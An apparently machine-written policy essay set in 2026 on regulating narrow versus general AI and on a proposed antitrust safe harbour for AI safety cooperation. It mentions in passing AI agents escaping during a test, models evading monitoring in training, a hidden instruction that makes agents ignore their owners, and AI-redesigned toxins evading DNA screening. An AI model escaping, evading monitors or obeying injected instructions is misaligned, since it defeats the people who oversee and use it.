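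Another safeguard applies when someone tries to turn a design into physical material, because many companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that AI could redesign known toxins so that some screening software missed them. Updated software caught most of the redesigned sequences, but not all. Screening is therefore a useful second barrier, but it is a poor reason to exempt the design tools from testing.

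### General capability from narrow services

A company might also assemble a general system from parts that each qualify as narrow. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that general capability does not require a single general agent. He describes a large collection of AI services that each do a limited job, such as translating text, recognising images or planning a route. Some services coordinate others, and some build new ones when a customer asks for something that no existing service can do. In this model, each service can stay narrow as long as there are enough of them and the system can make more.

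Drexler thinks this arrangement would be safer than one powerful agent. Developers can test each service separately, limit its knowledge and memory, and have competing services check its work. His favourite example is a translation service, which might need expert knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology to translate well but would use it only to turn one text into another. This supports lighter rules for narrow systems, because broad knowledge does not by itself give a system other goals.

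A complete collection of narrow AI services would, as Drexler says, be a form of general AI. Suppose a company offers 200 services and a coordinator that chooses among them. The coordinator also does just one job, so the company could claim that all 201 parts are narrow, even though a customer could ask the whole collection to research a market, design a product and run the advertising.

Testing AI services separately would not show that they work reliably together. If a job passes through 20 services, and each has an independent 99% chance of doing its part correctly, the chance that all succeed is about 82% (0.99²⁰). Drexler acknowledges that a group of services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

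Aguirre welcomes systems made of several parts, provided people can monitor and control the whole. Regulators could therefore assess everything a customer can obtain through a single product, rather than each model separately. That would cover the company with 200 services, but not a customer who bought services from five companies and connected them.

Joint and several liability might also make small companies refuse to supply components for larger AI systems. Suppose a small company supplies a protein-prediction service for $50,000 a year, and a large developer builds the service into an agent that causes $300 million of damage. If a court held both companies liable, victims could try to collect the whole sum from the small one. A sensible rule would let the supplier keep its safe harbour unless it knew, or should have known, that its service would add a dangerous ability to the agent.

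The later essay *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* extends the services model to language models and systems that also handle images. The safe harbour is less of a loophole for these systems because at least one component is plainly general.

### Harm that depends on use

Narrow systems can do a great deal of harm because many people depend on their decisions. Suppose a program that only ranks job applications, and has no ability to escape human control, rejects qualified women five percentage points more often than qualified men. If two million qualified women apply through it, it rejects 100,000 more of them than it would at the men's rate.

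The EU's AI Act regulates many systems by their use for this reason. As adopted in 2024, it classes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need independent assessment. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties, which EU lawmakers have since delayed, do not depend on how general the system is.

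Aguirre's proposal is largely compatible with this approach. He says a self-driving car should still face the considerable regulation it does now, and the safe harbour would only protect its maker from the extra liability. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of *Keep The Future Human* on controllable AI tools, he also warns about deepfakes, lost jobs and content tailored to be addictive to an individual. He proposes separate laws for such harms, because a ban on general agents would not prevent them.

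*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that use-based rules are a bad way to govern the most capable general systems. A model may learn during training to deceive people, and its users usually cannot detect this. Legislators also cannot foresee every use of a system that can do almost anything.

Their main example of excessive regulation is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, banking, insurance and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment before posting a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw it. Using a language model to draft the advertisement might also have required an assessment.

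These are good objections to regulating a general assistant through its uses, but they are much weaker for narrow systems, which usually have a few obvious uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that assessments might be reasonable when a bank or an insurer uses AI to decide on a loan or a claim, and they leave the regulation of narrow systems aside.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the strictest rules to large developers, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on general AI research. They compare frontier developers to banks because these developers keep changing their models and have to protect them from theft and sabotage. Bad management can make a bank's products dangerous overnight, whereas a pill does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

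Some of these dangers do not come from any particular model. A hostile government might steal a secret training method that a developer failed to protect. Or a company might own two models that are fairly safe alone but might not be together, such as a powerful agent that lacks specialist biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Rules for the whole company could cover both cases.

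Generality still matters in this approach. The definition that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest counts only spending on models that can do "a wide range of intellectual tasks". A drug company that spent $2 billion a year on models that only design proteins would probably not qualify. A developer-based law would therefore have to separate general from narrow research, but it would do so when counting a company's spending instead of when classifying each model.

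A company could try to avoid the threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. But they concede that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities will spread to smaller developers, though they recommend investing heavily in making essential infrastructure more resistant to attack.

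Policymakers must decide what developers have to do, as well as which ones to regulate. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no existing law requires a frontier developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks. Lawfare discusses one way to fill that gap, which the executive branch is considering. A self-regulatory organisation would write binding rules for all frontier developers, under a government supervisor. Companies could appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court. The main worry, as with other standards an industry writes for itself, is that the largest developers would control the organisation.

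### Four regimes and three systems

A fourth approach is to regulate a system only once tests show that it has a specified dangerous ability. The table compares how all four approaches would treat three systems. The first is a classifier that looks for tumours in X-rays, made by a company that spends $40 million a year on research. The second is a protein design model from a university laboratory. The third is an agent that writes software, uses websites and works for days without help, from a developer that spends $3 billion a year on general AI.

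| What triggers strict rules | Medical image classifier | Protein design model | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generality** | Too lax if no other law checks its accuracy | Too lax if it can help design toxins | About right, but too strict for a weak or closely supervised agent |
| **Use** | About right | Too lax, because a criminal will not declare the real use | Too strict for routine office work, too lax on dangers that arise in training |
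| **Developer** | Too lax, because the company is too small | Too lax, for the same reason | About right, but too lax on an equally capable agent from a small developer |
| **Demonstrated capability** | Too lax, because a missed tumour is not the kind of danger the tests look for | About right if the tests are good | Too lax if the tests miss an ability or come too late |

A classifier that detects tumours in medical scans belongs under rules for medical devices. Its developer should have to show that it is accurate for the kinds of patients and scanners that hospitals will use it with. Requiring the developer to assess whether it might try to escape human control would waste money. If a frontier developer made the same classifier, rules based on who developed a system could be too strict unless they distinguished the classifier from the company's other work.

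The protein model shows the limits of regulating by use. Its official use is medical research, which deserves encouragement, but someone who wanted to misuse it would state the same purpose. A university could afford to build it, so a $1 billion spending threshold would not cover it. A test for specified dangerous abilities suits this model best. The test should take place before the laboratory releases the model for download, because the laboratory cannot recall copies afterwards. A model that passed could keep its safe harbour.

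The general agent needs the most oversight, and no single trigger for stricter rules is enough. Testing for dangerous abilities seems the fairest method, since a harmless agent would not face stricter rules. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that experts still disagree about how to measure some of these abilities, and that many may appear during training, before a regulator has a finished system to test. Developers also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them brings stricter rules. Compulsory tests by outsiders would reduce that problem, though they could still miss abilities nobody thought to test for.

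Developers also need to know in advance which results matter. ARI (2026) says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models using criteria it has not specified. If so, a developer cannot prepare for the decision or show that it was wrong. Published tests would be fairer, even if the government kept the most sensitive questions secret.

Developer-based rules can apply from the start of training, so they suit a company with a $3 billion budget. They would miss a start-up that spent $100 million and built an equally capable agent, perhaps by using better methods. A capability test could bring the start-up under the same rules before it released the agent.

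## Should a safe harbour be limited by system, by risk or by conduct?

The boundary between narrow and general AI could also determine which companies may coordinate. Developers of highly general systems would be allowed to cooperate on safety, while competition law would still apply in full to everyone else. This would combine the two proposals called "safe harbour".

Congress could instead protect cooperation against named risks, such as biological weapons, whatever kind of AI poses them. Or it could protect named conduct, such as sharing test results. The main bill before Congress combines a list of risks with a list of conduct and does not distinguish between narrow and general AI.

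### The case for covering only general AI

An exemption from competition law removes a legal protection from customers, so it should go no further than the danger requires. General agents are the hardest systems to test and control, and a developer that holds one back alone may lose its place to a rival. Transcription programs pose no such danger, and their users benefit when companies compete to make them cheaper and more accurate. Under a safe harbour for general AI only, developers A and B could agree to hold back their new agents for 60 days. If they agreed to hold back their transcription programs, customers could still sue.

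Few companies train highly general systems, so supervision would also be easier. The Justice Department could follow the joint projects of six frontier developers much more closely than those of 6,000 software companies.

Congress would need a threshold, and another bill contains one. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would regulate only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If a safe harbour used the same threshold, the companies that faced the strictest duties would also get permission to work together on meeting them. That seems fair to those companies, but Andrew Ferguson of the FTC distrusts this combination of regulation and immunity. The safe harbour would also depend on training compute, which is a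 weak measure of how general a model is.

A more serious problem is that some narrow systems are dangerous. Suppose two small companies discover that their protein design models can both produce a toxin that DNA-screening software misses. They want to withhold the models until the screening companies have updated their software. They have a better reason to wait than most developers, but a safe harbour for general AI would not protect them. Yet it would protect any agreement between A and B about their general models, even one on prices, unless the law also limited what they could agree on. A limit by system therefore cannot work alone.

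### The risks and conduct in the July 2026 bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a companion bill in the House. The Senate bill's long title refers to "frontier model risks", but its provisions apply to AI of any size or generality, so the two protein design companies could use it. It covers the potential for AI to cause or suffer any of six things:

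1. **Foreign misuse.** China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils, weaponises or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. **Weapons.** AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. **Critical infrastructure.** AI disrupts essential systems, or causes operators to lose control of them, with a likely significant effect on security or public health.
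4. **Loss of oversight.** The people responsible for an AI system become much less able to monitor it, restrict it or shut it down.
5. **Self-improvement.** AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the four dangers above.
6. **Unauthorised access.** Someone gains access that creates a substantial risk of one of those five dangers, or that benefits one of the four countries.

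The sponsors emphasise the first risk. As an example, Just Security cites a claim by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3. The fifth risk matters more for pacing. Dario Amodei wants to slow development partly because AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, so developers could try to justify a fairly general slowdown as a response to that risk.

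The bill protects two kinds of conduct. Companies may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, and assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. They may also agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce such a risk. Testing can itself create risks, as when the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test.

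Latta had offered an earlier version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), protected exchanges of information for "coordinating strategies" on delay, but left some doubt about whether companies could agree on the delay itself. The July bill protects agreements as well, so it covers an output restriction that courts might otherwise hold illegal per se.

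### How the protection would work in court

The bill creates an affirmative defence, so the companies must prove they qualify for it. Suppose A and B delay their models and a subscriber sues. If the subscriber proves an unlawful agreement, A and B must show it is more likely than not that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill lets other purposes account for only an "insubstantial part" of the action.

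Companies could not be certain that the exemption would protect them. If the defence failed, A and B would owe triple damages, so a cautious company might refuse to join. Congress could reduce that liability by limiting damages to the actual loss, as it has done for research ventures that notify the government.

Companies that receive information or assistance must use it for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. If B learned about a flaw in A's unreleased model, B's security staff could use the warning to check their own model, but B would need to keep the warning from its sales team.

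For a coordinated delay, the companies must also give the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction before the delay begins. They do not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so A and B could start the delay the same day they send the notice.

The attorney general could then ask a court to stop them. The companies would lose their protection from such an order if they could not prove their purpose, or if the attorney general showed that the delay would probably increase the covered risks overall. An administration that opposed a slowdown could argue that 60 days would use up a third to a half of the American lead over foreign developers, which Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum estimates at four to six months. A and B could reply that nobody can distil an unreleased model.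 The court would have to decide which effect was larger, with little evidence about either.

The June version gave enforcers more power. The FTC would also have received the notice, and either agency could have removed the exemption by finding that the companies had acted in bad faith or were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill omits both provisions. Companies would gain certainty, because an unsympathetic official could no longer cancel their protection, but there would be no clear way to stop a good-faith delay that is much longer than necessary. European law would require the companies to show that every restriction was indispensable, and the July bill has no equivalent test.

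A *Just Security* article by people who advised the bill's sponsors says the safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". This is reasonable for the sharing provision, which requires internal controls and excludes price-fixing and boycotts. It is harder to accept for delays, because the bill does not limit their length or require evidence that the danger is serious.

### Supporters, critics and prospects

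An unusually broad coalition supports the bill. The announcement from Senator Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), lists 14 supporting organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and the America First Policy Institute. Google is the only frontier developer on the list. The announcement from Senator Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), adds supportive statements from scholars at the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute. It also quotes Gail Slater, the former head of the antitrust division, who calls the exemption "well crafted" to minimise the competition risks of sharing information.

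Most of these supporters talk about Chinese espionage and sharing information about threats, and hardly any mention delays. Banks's office calls the bill a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor", and its list of key provisions leaves out delays. Schiff's office describes them as delays to "high-risk AI models", a limit that the bill does not contain. Some members of the coalition might therefore object if developers used the bill to slow down.

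Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI gives a good reason to pass at least the sharing provision. Once companies can coordinate without legal risk, he says, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". If they still stayed silent, the public would learn that antitrust law had not been the main obstacle.

The published criticism is mostly about AI exemptions in general. PYMNTS reports in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Senator Josh Hawley, who opposes an exemption, sits on the committee that will consider the Senate bill. Most of the experts in a U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey also oppose an exemption, but at least one was willing to accept it, arguing that tolerating explicit coordination without a formal rule would put the law on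 "a slippery slope".

Congress has made little visible progress. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* shows that the Senate sent its bill to the Judiciary Committee, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* shows the same for the House version. Neither committee appears to have voted. The annual defence bill offered a faster route, and Gold reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow AI exemption in it.

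Negotiations over the defence bill were continuing on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress does not pass the safe harbour before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it under new Democratic majorities. They would have some allies in a new AI safety caucus of more than two dozen members, led by Whitesides and a Republican House cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran.

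### Four cases

The table applies each limit to four kinds of cooperation. "Sharing only" means a safe harbour that protects only exchanges of technical safety information. The last column shows the probable result under the July bill.

| Case | General AI only | Named risks only | Sharing only | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing a new vulnerability** | Protected if the model is general | Protected if the flaw could lead to a named danger | Protected | Protected if the flaw could lead to one of the six risks |
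| **60-day delay** | Protected, whatever the motive | Protected if the delay addresses a named danger | Not protected | Protected with notice and proof of purpose |
| **Joint minimum price for access** | Protected unless the law excludes prices | Possibly protected | Not protected | Probably not protected, but the wording is unclear |
| **Pause on a general model that also runs narrow products** | Unclear for the narrow products | Protected if the pause addresses a named danger | Not protected | Protected, including its effects on the narrow products |

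Limiting a safe harbour by conduct works best for vulnerabilities. Suppose an engineer at developer A finds a hidden instruction that makes AI agents ignore their owners. It works on A's general agent, on developer B's, and on a small company's program for booking appointments. A safe harbour limited to general AI would protect her warning to B but not the one to the small company.

A limit by risk would make her judge the flaw before she understands it. In a booking program, the flaw might cause a few missed appointments, but in an agent that controls a water plant, it could endanger a city. The July bill eases this problem because it covers cooperation to identify and evaluate a potential risk, as well as to fix one. Still, a rule that protected technical information about security flaws would be easier for her to follow.

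To deal with the 60-day delay, a safe harbour needs to be limited by risk. A list of permitted sharing would not cover the delay, and a limit by system would protect it too easily. Under the July bill, the outcome would depend largely on how A and B used the time. If their joint tests took only 20 days, a court could hardly call the other 40 insubstantial. If the tests took 58 days and the companies spent the other two writing up the results, they would have a much better case.

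Motives would be harder to judge. An executive at A might write that the delay would also protect sales of its current model. A and B could reply that they wanted the delay for safety and that protecting sales was only a welcome side effect. Plaintiffs would search for such messages, and the outcome might depend on how many people wrote them and how senior those people were.

### An agreement on prices

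Suppose A and B each sell access to a model that is very good at finding security flaws. The going price is $1,000 a month. They agree to charge at least $5,000, because a high price would keep out casual criminals and pay for closer monitoring of the remaining users.

The agreement might reduce misuse, but it might also increase the companies' revenue. If the number of customers fell from 10,000 to 3,000, monthly revenue would rise from $10 million to $15 million. A and B would struggle to prove that the extra revenue played no substantial part in their decision. They could reduce misuse without agreeing on a price, for example by each checking its customers' identities.

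The July bill should exclude this agreement more clearly. Its ban on price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts and exchanging price information applies only to the provision on sharing. The provision on delays protects agreements that limit the "use" of AI, and a minimum price limits use. A and B could argue that Congress chose not to apply the ban to the provision on delays. The argument would probably fail, because courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly, but a safe harbour should not leave the question open.

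The June version had the same gap, perhaps because a joint delay can itself look like a boycott. Applying the whole ban to delays might cancel the protection the sponsors wanted to give. They could instead apply only the bans on fixing prices, dividing markets and exchanging price information. A and B can wait 60 days without doing any of those things.

### Spillover into narrow products

Many narrow products run on general models, so a pause on general AI can affect customers who never use a general product. Suppose company A's general model also powers a translation service with 2 million subscribers, and company B's powers a competing service. During training, both companies find that their next models have begun to evade monitoring, so they agree to stop training for six months. The translation services have shown no dangerous behaviour, but they will not get the better models they were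 due to receive.

If the improvement would have been worth $1 a month to each of A's translation subscribers, they would lose $12 million over the six months and could claim $36 million in triple damages. If a safe harbour for general AI protects the companies from that claim, it weakens competition in translation, which it was supposed to leave alone. If it allows the claim, A may refuse to pause even when the general model is dangerous.

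The July bill would probably protect A and B. If they proved their purpose, no part of their pause would violate the antitrust laws, even where it affected translation. Their notice would have to describe the scope of the restriction, but the bill does not explicitly require them to list the narrow products that depend on the model. The Justice Department could not stop the pause just because it harmed translation customers.

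Congress could reduce the harm by requiring each company to keep competing in its narrow products with its existing model. A and B could still change prices, improve their apps and fine-tune the current model for translation. Fine-tuning may need very little computing power, as it did for the law firm's contract reviewer, so the rule could allow companies to adapt a model to one task during a pause but cap the computing power they use, perhaps at 1% of the original training run. The cap would be meant to stop them from training a stronger general model and calling it translation work.

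This would not preserve all the competition, because some improvements in translation come only from a better general model, and A and B would have to wait for those. In the meantime, a specialist company that trained its own translation model would gain customers. That is good for competition but gives A and B another reason not to pause.

The spillover is much worse if the danger lies in a model already on sale. The July bill also protects agreements to limit the use of AI, so A and B could agree to withdraw their current models. Their translation services would then stop unless the companies could switch them to older versions. Hospitals and other customers that relied on the services would need time to find a replacement. An agreement to withdraw a model should therefore have to meet a higher standard than an agreement to stop training a new one, and the companies should have to keep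 a safe older version available where they can.

### Expiry dates, open membership and outside observers

A safe harbour can also set an expiry date, restrict who may take part and require outside observers, but the July bill does none of these.

An expiry date forces Congress to check whether a law still fits a technology that changes quickly, but unrelated disputes can block a renewal. Political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term extension of the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, according to ArcaMax, though that law protects companies and not the agency. A draft AI bill that Trahan supports would extend the 2015 law to 2035.

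Expiry dates make more sense for delays than for warnings. Engineers will need to warn one another about security flaws for as long as AI exists, so the protection for warnings could be permanent. Permission to delay could end after three years unless Congress renewed it. Each delay could also have its own limit, such as 90 days, after which the companies would have to give a new notice and show what they had learned.

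Open membership would partly answer the complaint that safe harbours favour large companies. *Just Security* points out that no start-ups belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and that a small company has fewer lawyers to review each contact with a competitor. The July bill would protect small developers too, but it would not require anyone to include them.

Sharing dangerous information with every developer raises the risk of a leak. Suppose each company that receives a warning has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six recipients and about 63% with 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A sensible rule would admit any developer that met published security standards, whatever its size, and would send the fix to other developers even if they could not see the details of the attack.

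Wide membership makes an agreed delay more effective but leaves customers with no other supplier. Developers should therefore be free to stay out, and members should not be allowed to punish those that do, for example by refusing to rent them computing power.

Outside observers would be most useful when companies discuss a delay. An official could stop a conversation that moved from test results to prices, and could later tell a court what the companies had said. Schiff's office expects some cooperation to go through bodies that include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, so officials might often be present anyway. Engineers who need to report a flaw at night should not have to wait for an official, and a written record of the exchange would be enough.

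Under the July bill, the Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notice secret and could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Secrecy makes sense while attackers can still exploit a flaw, but less so afterwards. When the delay ended, the companies could publish the notice without the dangerous technical details, so customers could check whether the companies had run the tests they promised.
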